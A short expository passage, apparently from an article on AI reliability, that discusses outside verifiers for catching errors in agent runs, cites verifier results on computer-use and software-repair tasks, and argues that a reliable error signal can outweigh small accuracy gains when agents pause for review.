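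Having a reliable outside verifier is another reason to prioritise accuracy, since the verifier can find errors without using the model's confidence. A program's tests can catch many coding errors this way. Rahman and colleagues trained a verifier with 4 billion parameters to find mistakes in agents' runs. Using it to choose among several attempts raised success from 81.8% to 90.2% on a set of computer tasks, but only from 75.6% to 78.0% on software repairs. A stronger general model is not necessarily a good verifier. None of the six leading models they tested located the first mistake in more than a third of the software or computer-use runs.

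A reliable error signal should be worth more than extra accuracy when errors are serious, the checkers are good and the gain in accuracy is only a few points. A hospital whose doctors correct most of the doubtful answers they see would be worse off with intervention A, even if each undetected error cost the hospital only a few times as much as a check. The same applies to an agent that can pause for review before an irreversible step, if its confidence at that step has been shown to separate right actions from wrong ones.
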